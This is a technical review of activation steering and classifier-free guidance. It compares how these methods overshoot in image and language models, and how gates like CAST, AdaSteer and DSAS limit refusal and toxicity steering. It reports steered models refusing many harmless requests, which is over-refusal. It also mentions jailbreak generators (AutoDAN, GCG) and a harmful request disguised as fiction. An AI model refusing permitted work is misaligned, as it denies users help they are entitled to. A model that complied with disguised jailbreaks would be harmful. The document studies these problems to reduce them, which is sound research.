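A push that raises a score from 0.90 to 0.92 closes a fifth of the gap to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 20%. Entanglement is the square root of the average squared change in the scores that the push was not meant to affect. Squaring the changes keeps increases and decreases from canceling out.

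They chose not to test amplifying refusal. The unsteered models already refused more than 95% of the harmful requests, and earlier research had found that adding a refusal vector makes models refuse everything. They tested removing refusal instead.

Their experiments on social bias are closer to the case of a model with little to gain, because the models already did well on the bias tests. Steering always closed less than 20% of the remaining gap. The researchers suggest that the high starting scores explain this, but that can be only part of the explanation, since their measure already divides by the remaining gap. The same steering still changed how often Gemma and Qwen hallucinated (made false or unsupported claims), in ways the researchers could not predict.

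As a side effect, steering against hallucination made Gemma agree more often with left-wing opinions and Llama with right-wing ones, even though the goal was the same for both. Across the models, these shifts reached 28% to the left and 25% to the right.

Social behaviors, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation, were among the most affected, while reasoning scores changed by less than 2%. That stability is surprising after the heavy losses in the Phi-3 Mini refusal experiment, and is probably because Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions more than slightly. Without this filter, steering against hallucination and refusal was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

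Even with the filter, entanglement in social behavior still exceeded 10% in Llama. A steered model can therefore pass a check on ordinary instructions and an exam even though it behaves differently toward users. Steering the model only on prompts that resembled the target reduced entanglement in most cases but did not eliminate it.

When steering is less careful, accuracy may fall as the push moves activations further in unintended directions. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) measures this unintended movement and reports that, on Qwen2.5-14B, its correlation with accuracy was stronger than −0.9 across six benchmarks. This does not prove that the movement lowers accuracy, because a stronger push could cause both.

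### Steering compared with prompting

A developer can also ask a model for more of a behavior. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared simple prompts with Auto Steer, Goodfire's commercial tool, which chooses SAE features from a description of the desired behavior. They tried 14 behaviors, such as being funny or diplomatic, while the models answered 171 MMLU questions. A judge model scored behavior and coherence on scales that go up to 5.

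| | Behavior | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unsteered | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best overall balance. But on the larger model, the prompts raised the behavior score by only 0.02, so they may have preserved accuracy because they barely changed the behavior. The researchers also tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, and a weaker setting might have done less damage.

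Answers to exam questions are already professional, analytical and technical, and Auto Steer could add little to those qualities. Steering toward one of these traits also reduced accuracy less than steering toward an absent one. The 8B model scored 60.8% when steered toward diplomacy, which was already common, and 32.2% when steered toward humor, which was absent. With diplomacy, it answered about six fewer questions correctly than without steering.

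This seems to conflict with the theory that the harm to answers on unrelated questions does not depend on how much of the trait the model already shows. However, Auto Steer chooses the features and their values separately for each behavior, so it may have pushed less hard toward traits that were already present. A diplomatic tone may also interfere less with an exam answer than jokes do. A fair test would use the same steering strength for every trait and vary only how much of the trait the model showed at the start.

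In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison of 23 steering methods, using a suite of tests called SteerScope. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, trying a range of strengths wherever a method allowed it. One of their 15 metrics measures how clearly a target concept appears in the answers. Eleven measure side effects, including lost knowledge, worse math, social bias and false refusals. The other three measure how well steering carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

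No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting method without having more side effects on average. In the prompting method, another language model wrote a separate prompt for each concept. The table shows part of the comparison for the 9-billion-parameter model, with each method at its best overall setting. All three scores are out of 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
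|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| Difference-of-averages vector | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ordinary steering vector had less than half the effect of the written prompt and reduced the relevance of answers over nine times as much. A-PSR, a trained method that steers every layer and varies its strength from token to token, did far better than the ordinary vector. It had more effect than the written prompt but also more side effects, so choosing between them depends on how much a developer values the extra effect. The fixed prompt produced about the same gain as A-PSR but made answers less relevant.

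The average of the eleven side effects gives each the same weight, which is debatable, so Yang and colleagues recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of the sets, there was still no other method with both more effect and fewer side effects than the written prompt. When they drew weights that mostly favored a few metrics, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

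Side effects also grew when users wrote in languages other than English. On the smaller model, the ordinary vector added about as much of the concept in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages. A strength that looks acceptable in English may be too high in other languages.

Prompting also affects behaviors it was not meant to change. In a small preliminary test on political questions, Anthropic found that prompts had unintended effects comparable to those of feature steering. The system prompt for Phi-3 Mini also made the model refuse harmless requests, though it did not lower its exam scores. The case for prompting is strongest when a developer needs to preserve the model's accuracy and fluency.

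### When a weak push helps

Some weak pushes improved scores unrelated to the target concept. Yang and colleagues examined this on MMLU by reversing the steering direction in the smaller Gemma model. Some of the gains disappeared, and others turned into losses.

Pushing in one direction raised the score, and pushing in the other lowered it. The quadratic damage cannot explain this difference because it is the same for a push and its reverse. The linear term that comes with imperfect training can, because it changes sign with the push. Entanglement could then help a model whose target behavior has no room to grow, for instance if a push toward politeness also made the model read questions more carefully.

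Some of these improvements could be due to chance, since the researchers tried many methods and strengths and a few were bound to look good. A lucky gain would also tend to disappear when the direction was reversed, so the cases where reversal pushed accuracy below the unsteered level are better evidence that the direction mattered.

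## How classifier-free guidance overshoots

Classifier-free guidance (CFG) amplifies the difference that a prompt makes to a model's output. It needs only a description of the desired result, as prompting does, but it also has a number that sets the strength of the effect, as steering does. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the method for image generators, where overshoot is easy to see because colors become garish and pictures made from the same prompt start to look alike.

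### Extrapolating past the prompt

A diffusion model creates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it over a few dozen steps. At each step, it predicts the finished image and moves part of the way toward that prediction. Developers train the model to predict both with a condition, such as a text prompt or the label "castle", and without one, usually by leaving the condition out of 10–20% of the training examples.

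If D_c is the prediction with the condition and D_u is the prediction without it, the guided prediction is

D = D_u + w(D_c − D_u)

The number w is the *guidance scale*. At w = 0 the condition has no effect, and at w = 1 the result is the ordinary prediction with the condition. Any value above 1 extrapolates past that prediction, which is easier to see in the equivalent form

D = D_c + (w − 1)(D_c − D_u)

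If a pixel has a brightness of 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it, a scale of 3 sets it to 0.8.

Developers extrapolate because unguided images often lack detail or match the prompt poorly. The difference D_c − D_u points toward images that are more recognizable as examples of the condition. *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching* (Peng and Ma, 2026) shows how extrapolation can go too far. In the paper's simplest example, each class of image is a cluster of points, and the clusters lie on a circle. As a point moves outward through one cluster, the probability that it belongs to that cluster keeps rising, even after it has passed all the real examples.

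At the first step the image is pure noise, so the best unconditional prediction is the center of the circle and the best conditional prediction is the middle of the cluster. If the cluster is at distance 1 from the center, a guidance scale of 3 puts the combined prediction at distance 3. The two predictions move closer together as the noise clears, but the result can stay displaced by the early steps. Guidance can also draw neighboring paths together, which reduces variety.

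### What too much guidance looks like

*Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2024) compares low and high guidance scales in Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model. Low scales gave varied but fuzzy images. Higher scales made the images crisper, but also simplified their composition, pulled them toward a few templates per prompt, and made their colors unnaturally strong. Researchers call exaggerated color and contrast *oversaturation*, which is unrelated to the saturation of a steered behavior. Users don't ask for stronger colors in the prompt, so oversaturation is also a form of entanglement. *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) also reports oversaturation in video.

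The best guidance scale depends on the subject. In *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026), scales of 1 to 5 distorted the leaves of monstera plants, and a scale of 12 oversaturated the images. Lower scales were enough for zebras, which vary less in appearance. A single scale for every prompt will therefore be too high for some.

Automatic scores can hide the problem. *Guidance Matters* (2026) found that scores on all but two of the image metrics it examined improved as the guidance scale rose from 5.5 to 20.

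### Removing the part that adds contrast

In *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024) split the difference Δ = D_c − D_u into two parts. One is parallel to the current prediction D_c:

Δ_∥ = (Δ · D_c / ‖D_c‖²) D_c

The other part, Δ_⊥, is the remainder, which is orthogonal to D_c. Adding the parallel part multiplies the whole image by a number. If pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white, a number greater than 1 makes bright areas brighter and dark areas darker.

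In a two-pixel image, the values might be (0.6, −0.3) with the condition and (0.4, −0.3) without it, so the difference is (0.2, 0). The part of the difference parallel to the conditional values is (0.16, −0.08), and the orthogonal part is (0.04, 0.08). At a scale of 5, ordinary guidance adds four times the difference to the conditional values and gives (1.4, −0.3), which is outside the allowed range. Adding only the parallel part would give (1.24, −0.62), the same image with about twice the contrast. Adding only the orthogonal part would give (0.76, 0.02), which stays in range.

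Sadat and colleagues' method, *adaptive projected guidance* (APG), shrinks the parallel part, often nearly to zero. It also caps the length of the update and subtracts a fraction of earlier updates. They measured color saturation directly and image quality with two standard metrics, FID and recall. FID measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better. Recall measures how much of the variety of real images the generated ones cover.

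| Model and scale | FID, CFG → APG | Recall, CFG → APG | Color saturation, CFG → APG |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, 4 | 10.42 → 6.49 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
| DiT-XL/2, 4 | 19.14 → 9.34 | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 10 | 27.53 → 22.21 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.36 → 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, 15 | 26.29 → 25.35 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.28 → 0.18 |

The researchers then switched off one component at a time in tests on EDM2. When they left the parallel part at full size, saturation rose from 0.33 to 0.37, but FID rose only from 6.49 to 6.63. When they removed the cap on length, FID rose to 7.93 and recall fell to 0.56. The parallel part therefore seems to affect mainly color, while the loss of variety depends more on the size of the update. But even with the full parallel part, saturation was well below the 0.46 of ordinary guidance, so the other two components must also reduce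 it.

*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (Razavi, Leng and Zheng, 2026) measured the parallel part in *autoguidance*, a variant that extrapolates from a weaker model's prediction through a stronger model's. The weaker model was an earlier training checkpoint of the stronger one. The parallel part made up 50–60% of the update's length. With ordinary autoguidance, images became oversaturated above a scale of about 2. Removing the parallel part made scales of 2.5 to 3 usable.

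Removing the parallel part also shortens the update, which might by itself allow a higher scale. But by Pythagoras' theorem, the orthogonal part is still 80–87% as long as the whole update. Shortening the update to that length would raise the usable scale only from 2 to about 2.2. The actual increase is larger, which suggests that the update's direction matters as well as its size.

### Guiding only in the middle

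Kynkäänniemi and colleagues left the guidance update unchanged but applied it only within an interval of noise levels, setting the scale to 1 elsewhere. Guidance was harmful at the high noise levels at the start of sampling, useful in the middle, and largely unnecessary near the end.

Limiting guidance to the interval improved the best FID from 1.81 to 1.40 for the largest model tested on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. The model used guidance in only 6 of its 32 steps. The best guidance scale rose from 1.2 to 2.0, so the harm from early guidance had apparently forced developers to use weaker guidance in the steps where it helped. In Stable Diffusion XL, extending guidance to higher noise levels simplified the composition and oversaturated the colors. The interval reduced oversaturation, but very high scales could still cause it.

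The researchers also tried switching guidance on or off for one step at a time. These tests consistently underestimated the harm, which suggests that it builds up over consecutive steps. Testing a steering vector at a single token might also miss damage that builds up over an answer.

Recommendations for the early steps differ. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) recommends a larger scale early, to establish the image's overall structure, and a smaller one late, to avoid overly sharp, cartoonish details. Both approaches reduce guidance near the end.

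### Small changes that add up

To find which parts of the image oversaturate, Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, separated low frequencies, which carry broad areas of color and brightness, from high frequencies, which carry edges and texture. Images were still oversaturated with the high frequencies removed, so the problem had to lie in the low ones.

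They then looked for areas where the low frequencies barely change from one step to the next. Setting these areas to zero reduced oversaturation, but setting fast-changing areas to zero did not. They attribute this to steady pushes adding up. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.5 and receives a push of 0.01 at each of 30 steps. With a guidance scale of 1 it ends at 0.8, but with a scale of 5 it ends at 2, far past white. Pushes that keep changing direction partly cancel out.

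Their method sets a threshold at each step, one standard deviation above the average rate of change. It halves the low-frequency part of the guidance wherever the change falls below that threshold. (They say this covers about two thirds of locations and derive the factor of one half from that share. On the bell curve they assume, it would cover 84%, so the factor is better seen as a practical choice.)

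| FID | CFG | APG | Low-frequency method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, scale 5 | 37.45 | 39.40 | 38.70 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, scale 15 | 39.85 | 37.45 | 33.76 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, scale 5 | 91.35 | 92.54 | 91.67 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, scale 15 | 112.68 | 105.83 | 94.20 |

Both corrections helped at a scale of 15. At a scale of 5, where ordinary guidance caused less oversaturation, both made FID slightly worse on these two models. On Stable Diffusion 3, they improved FID even at 5.

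### Whether the solver is to blame

APG and the low-frequency method both treat oversaturation as the result of a redundant component in the guidance. *Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator* (Zhang, 2026) attributes at least part of it to the way the computer follows the guidance.

Removing noise amounts to solving a differential equation, which gives the direction in which the image should change at every noise level. A solver follows it in separate steps and assumes that the direction stays the same within each one. Consider a feature that distinguishes the condition from other images, and let the noise fall to a fraction r of its level in one step. In Zhang's mathematical model, the exact solution multiplies the feature's distance from its target by r^w, while a standard step multiplies it by

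1 − w(1 − r)

The exact solution and the standard step agree when the guidance scale w is 1. When w = 3 and a step halves the noise (r = 0.5), the exact solution leaves one eighth of the distance to the target. The standard step leaves −0.5 of that distance, so the image passes the target and ends up half as far away on the other side. At w = 7.5, a solver whose steps all shrink the noise by the same factor would need at least 74 steps to avoid overshooting.

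Zhang's repair changes one coefficient so that the step multiplies the distance by r^w, with no extra computation. In a severe test, with a scale of 9 and only 8 steps, it improved FID on small photographs from 27.86 to 20.88. The images matched their labels 94.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% under ordinary guidance. However, KID, a related measure of image quality, was better under ordinary guidance. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the repair sharply reduced oversaturation at a scale of 12, and the images matched their prompts almost as well.

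These results do not show that the solver is the main cause. When steps are large, the repair also weakens the guidance. In the example above, it multiplies the difference between the two predictions by 0.375 instead of 1, and weaker guidance would reduce oversaturation whatever its cause. Zhang also found that the repair did not bring the final images closer to those from ordinary guidance in 512 steps, which should contain little solver error.

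The mathematical model also gives images of the class the same average as images in general, so it leaves out any overshoot that guidance could cause by exaggerating a difference between the averages. In Peng and Ma's example, the class lies away from the center, and the displacement comes from the equation itself. In a one-dimensional example with perfect predictions, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues likewise found that applying guidance at every noise level pushed samples outside the real data. In their image experiments, the best interval of noise levels for guidance stayed the same when they halved or doubled the number of sampling steps. However, the best guidance scales were low, so solver error may have been small.

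Zhang treats the distortion in the equation and the solver's error as separate problems. Both probably contribute to oversaturation when the scale is high and the steps are few. One could measure the solver's share by holding the scale fixed and adding steps until the colors stop changing. Any oversaturation that remained would need another explanation.

Luo, Yao and Li (2026), in *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, propose a third cause. A trained model's predictions contain errors, and some of these move images around within the distribution without changing it overall, much as stirring does not change an evenly mixed liquid. Guidance produces a different distribution, in which the same errors no longer balance out. In simulations with simple distributions, this effect accounted for most of the gap between learned and perfect predictions at high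 guidance scales. The effect does not explain the harm that guidance causes even when predictions are perfect.

Peng and Ma's remedy doesn't require knowing the cause. They point out that a fixed scale applies the same multiplier wherever the result lands. Their method caps the length of the guided prediction at a set multiple of the length of the ordinary prediction with the condition. With a cap of 1.5, the first step in the circle example would aim for a distance of 1.5 instead of 3. The method doesn't change ordinary guidance that is already within the cap. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) also makes the scale depend on the current state of the image.

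### Guidance for text

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied the same formula to the logits of language models:

L = L_u + w(L_c − L_u)

Here L_c contains the logits with the prompt and L_u the logits without it. Language models need no special training for this, because they can already continue a text without its prompt, but guidance requires two runs of the model for each token. After the softmax, the probability of a token is proportional to

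p_c · (p_c / p_u)^(w − 1)

For image models that generate a picture one token at a time, *Progress by Pieces* (2025) gives this form, in which the push depends on the ratio of the two probabilities.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one of them begins the desired behavior. With the prompt it has a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. Without the prompt it has a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. At w = 3, guidance multiplies the odds of 19 by (19/1)², which is 361, and the probability rises to about 0.9999. The table shows what happens when the probability without the prompt is higher:

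| Without the prompt | With the prompt | Guidance multiplies the odds by | Guided probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 361 | 0.9999 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 4.5 | 0.988 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.74 |

Guidance has no effect at any scale when the prompt makes no difference. A fixed steering vector lacks this safeguard. If it raises the token's logit enough to multiply the odds by 361 in the first row, it will do the same in the third, where the model shows the behavior just as often without the prompt.

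This protects behaviors that come from training, which the model shows with or without the prompt, but not behaviors that the prompt itself has already brought out. In the first row, guidance pushes hardest even though the model already reaches 0.95 without it. The last row shows another risk, which is that when a prompt meant to encourage a common behavior makes it slightly less likely instead, guidance can make it much less likely.

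Razavi and colleagues may have seen this shrinking effect in images. CFG helped their model less than it helps standard ones. They guess that the model already represents so much about an image's content that its predictions with and without the class label are close.

### What happened to language models

Sanchez and colleagues found that a guidance scale of 1.5 improved results on many benchmarks. LLaMA-7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. But all four LLaMA models got worse at trivia questions, at yes-or-no questions about a passage, and at working out what a pronoun refers to. On the yes-or-no questions, the smallest GPT-2 model gained 8 points from 48.7%, while the largest LLaMA lost 2 from 84.8%. That fits the idea that stronger models have less to gain, although even models that started above 90% on a set of science questions improved.

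Code shows the loss of variety most clearly. The smallest of the code models, with 350 million parameters, gave these results:

| Guidance scale | Problems solved in one attempt | Problems solved in at least one of 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

A guidance scale of 1.1 slightly improved the model's results on single attempts but already reduced the number of problems it could solve in 100 attempts. The model no longer solved some problems that it had occasionally solved without guidance. A developer who measured only single attempts would have missed this.

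When the models worked through math problems in writing, mild guidance raised both accuracy and the share of answers in the required format. At high guidance scales, the answers still followed the format, but accuracy fell.

In another test, 71 people compared a chatbot's answers with and without guidance. The guidance amplified the difference between the chatbot's default system prompt and an edited one that asked, for example, for a sad response. At a guidance scale of 3, people judged that the guided answer followed the system prompt better in 75% of comparisons, and they rated both answers about equally relevant to the user's question. At scales of 4 and above, the guidance overshot and made answers less relevant to the question, which the researchers had not amplified.

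Guidance can also reduce repetition. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, studied image models that write one token at a time. These models tend to repeat the previous token both with and without the condition. Without guidance, always choosing the most likely token gives almost solid blocks of color. If the tendency to repeat adds the same amount to a token's logit in both cases, it cancels when guidance subtracts the unconditional logit from the conditional one. Guidance then amplifies the texture that the condition adds and leaves the preference for repetition unchanged.

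Despite these results, CFG remains uncommon in language models, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026). Most of what researchers know about its overshoot therefore comes from image generation, and only some of it applies to safety behaviors.

### Where the comparison with images breaks down

The repairs for oversaturation rely on properties of images that text lacks. Multiplying an image by a number changes its contrast. When all of a language model's logits are scaled up, its most likely tokens become even more likely, which reduces variety but does not change which token ranks first. Removing the parallel part of the update might restore some variety, but it could not correct a model whose most likely answer to a harmless question had become a refusal. Changing only the length of an activation vector has less effect inside the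 network, because later layers rescale the activations.

A diffusion model revises the whole image at every step, so a developer can turn guidance off at the noise levels where it does harm. A language model cannot revise a token it has already written, and its text has no noise level. The closest equivalent would be a gate that turns steering on only at certain tokens. The formula for the logits is exact at each token, so text generation has no counterpart to solver error, and smaller steps cannot fix guidance that overshoots.

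The harms differ too. Less variety is a serious loss in an image generator, but it matters little to most people in a model's refusals. Garish colors are also easy to see in a picture, whereas a needless refusal can be polite and well written, so a tester has to know that the request was harmless to recognize the mistake.

The largest difference may be that an image prompt describes what the user wants in that image, while a safety instruction applies to every request, including those it was never meant to affect. In the Phi-3 Mini experiment, a system prompt raised refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 90.5% to 96.5%, and refusals of safe ones from 21.6% to 55.2%. Suppose every prompt in each group had exactly those probabilities and the first token decided whether the model refused. Guidance at a scale of 3 would then raise refusals of unsafe prompts to 99.6% and refusals of safe ones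 to 96%. Real prompts vary, so the actual increase could be smaller, but guidance shifts the answer most where the instruction already changes it most, which here is on the harmless requests.

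## Deciding when to steer

A steering vector added at every token affects harmless requests as much as harmful ones. *Conditional steering* makes the intervention depend on the prompt or on the model's current activations. A *gate* is the rule or classifier that determines whether to steer, and sometimes how strongly. Many gates estimate whether a request is harmful, but not whether the model would have refused it without steering.

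### Checking the prompt once

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CAST, a method that uses two vectors. The behavior vector v is an ordinary steering vector for refusal. CAST uses the condition vector c to help recognize harmful prompts and never adds it to the activations.

To build c, they generated 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories and paired each one with an everyday request from the Alpaca dataset. They averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens and used principal component analysis to find a direction that separates the two groups. They then searched for the layer and the threshold θ that best sorted the training prompts into those groups.

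When a new prompt arrives, CAST works as follows:

1. The model processes the prompt, and CAST takes the activation h at the chosen layer.
2. It projects h onto c and computes the cosine similarity between h and that projection.
3. It compares the similarity with θ.
4. If the prompt counts as harmful, CAST adds αv at the chosen layers for every token of the answer. Otherwise it adds nothing.

In one formula,

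h → h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · αv

where f is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Apart from a small adjustment that the researchers make in practice, this similarity is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. It is therefore the same for an activation that points along c and one that points the opposite way. That may be why the best rule steered above the threshold in four of the seven models tested and below it in the other three.

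The test used 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones:

| Share of prompts refused | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8% | 99.1% | 83.3% | 2.4% | 98.6% | 3.0% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
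| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% | 100% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

CAST kept most of the gain from always steering and avoided nearly all of the over-refusal. Qwen 1.5 32B, in the last row, is the closest to a model that already shows the behavior. Steering it on every prompt added 17 refusals of harmful prompts and 388 of harmless ones, while CAST added 27 refusals of harmful prompts and 1 of a harmless prompt.

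CAST produced more refusals of harmful prompts than constant steering did, even though it gives every prompt either its steered answer or its unsteered one. Unless chance in the sampling explains the difference, constant steering must have stopped the model from refusing at least ten harmful prompts that it refused without steering.

Two features of the test make the results look better than they might in use. Alpaca requests are plainly harmless, so they don't test the gate on questions that only sound dangerous, like those in XSTest. The researchers also counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a word such as "illegal" or "violence", which a compliant answer to a harmful prompt could easily contain.

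CAST checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt, so it cannot react if an answer turns harmful halfway through, and it keeps steering after the model has written "I can't help with that". *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a gate with the same limitation. The gate compares the activation at the last prompt token with its nearest neighbors among stored examples of unwanted activations, then uses the resulting value for the whole answer.

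### Harmful prompts that the model already refuses

Whether a prompt is harmful and whether the model is about to refuse it are separate questions. Four requests show how gates based on each would behave:

| Request | Harmful? | Would the model refuse unsteered? | Gate that detects harm | Gate that detects a missing refusal | Gate that requires both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a botnet | Yes | Yes | Steers | Does nothing | Does nothing |
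| Build a botnet, disguised as a scene in a novel | Yes | No | Steers | Steers | Steers |
| Advice on changing careers | No | No | Does nothing | Steers | Does nothing |
| How to kill a Python process | No | Yes, wrongly | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |

A perfect detector of harm would still trigger steering on the plain botnet request, which the model already refuses. Only a gate that checks for a missing refusal avoids this unnecessary steering. Used alone, however, that gate would also push the model to refuse the career advice request, since the model is not refusing that either. To steer refusal, a developer needs both checks. For a trait that is welcome almost everywhere, such as honesty, checking whether the model already shows it could be enough. The projection methods of Herbster and colleagues are based on this idea.

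Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, measure both things. They compute a refusal direction d_R by subtracting the average activation on harmful prompts that the model answered from the average on harmful prompts that it refused. A second direction, d_H, runs from harmful prompts that the model answered to harmless ones that it answered. The position of a new prompt along each direction sets a strength through a straight line:

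α_R = w_R · p_R + b_R and α_H = w_H · p_H + b_H

h → h + α_R v_R + α_H v_H

Here p_R and p_H are the two positions, and the researchers fitted the lines to the strengths needed to change the model's decision on sample prompts. α_R increases with a prompt's distance from refusal, while α_H increases the more harmless the prompt looks, and the α_H term pushes toward answering. By the paper's formula, v_H is a multiple of the refusal direction, so both terms move the activation along the same line and the estimate of harm changes only how far it moves.

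The average positions in Llama 3.1 8B, for requests that the unsteered model answered, show why one measurement is not enough:

| Requests | Position along refusal | Position along harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks written by AutoDAN | −75 | −17 |
| Attacks written by GCG | −26 | −17 |
| Ordinary requests from AlpacaEval | −51 | +6 |
| Safe requests from XSTest | −41 | +18 |

AutoDAN and GCG are programs that search for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Ordinary requests lie farther from refusal than GCG attacks do, so a gate that used only the refusal position would steer ordinary requests more strongly than the attacks. The harmlessness position distinguishes ordinary requests from these attacks.

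When Zhao and colleagues removed the α_H term, Llama resisted attacks about as often, at 91.6% compared with 91.9%. But it answered 74.4% of safe requests that sound dangerous, down from 97.8%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the same change lowered that share from 91.1% to 79.6%.

AdaSteer should steer less as a prompt gets closer to triggering a refusal, which would help avoid redundant steering. But Zhao and colleagues fitted the refusal line only on harmful prompts that the model had answered, and the strengths they report are also for answered requests. It remains unclear how strongly AdaSteer steers a model that is already refusing.

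### Gating each token

A gate can also make a new decision at every token. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, describe a method, DSAS, that trains a small classifier at each steered layer to tell unwanted text from neutral text. The classifier outputs a probability g between 0 and 1, and DSAS multiplies the push by it. For an ordinary steering vector this gives

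h → h + g(h) · αv, where g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ · h + b)))

At a strength of 2, a token with a probability of 0.9 receives a push of 1.8, and one with a probability of 0.02 receives 0.04. If an earlier layer has already moved the activation away from the unwanted behavior, the probability at the next layer falls and so does the push there, which avoids some redundant steering.

The researchers needed only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences to train the gate, plus 32 non-toxic sentences to build the steering vector. They varied the strength and kept the setting with the least toxicity among those that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU by at most 3%. The table shows the share of toxic continuations on prompts written to provoke them:

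| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Same vector at every token | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Same vector with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

MMLU scores with and without DSAS differed by less than 0.2 points. The gate did lower toxicity, because steering fewer tokens let the researchers steer those tokens harder for the same overall damage.

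One experiment shows that the gate can preserve a model's ordinary writing. The researchers used bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxicity, steered a model away from them, and gave it the opening of a fairy tale. With constant steering, the model continued with a remark about creating an instance of a "User" class in a computer program. With DSAS at twice the strength, it wrote about an old man who had many children.

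The DSAS classifier learns from averages over whole sentences because nobody has labeled which tokens make a sentence toxic. It may therefore respond more to the topic of the text than to what the model is about to write. For example, it could cause DSAS to steer strongly when the model has just read an insult but is about to reply politely.

### Gating each coordinate

Even when a token needs steering, some of its numbers may not. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two gates for the individual coordinates of an activation. The update to coordinate d is

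h_d → h_d + α · g(h) · s_d · m_d(h_d) · v_d

Here g is a token gate such as DSAS or CAST. The factor s_d is fixed in advance and equals 1 only if the coordinate reliably differs between toxic and non-toxic text. The factor m_d equals 1 if the coordinate's current value is more likely under a bell curve fitted to toxic examples than under one fitted to non-toxic examples.

Suppose a coordinate averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in non-toxic text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The two curves cross at 1, so GAPS steers a value of 1.6 and leaves 0.4 alone. A simpler gate that steers anything within 2.5 standard deviations of the toxic average would steer every value from −0.5 to 4.5, including 0.4. In all eight combinations of model, task and token gate tested, m_d reduced the unwanted behavior more than this range gate did.

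They used the same limits on perplexity and MMLU as the DSAS experiment, except that they measured MMLU by the probability of the correct answer:

| Toxic continuations | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with s_d | 2.06% | 3.18% |
| DSAS with m_d | 1.26% | 1.86% |
| DSAS with both (GAPS) | 0.48% | 2.32% |

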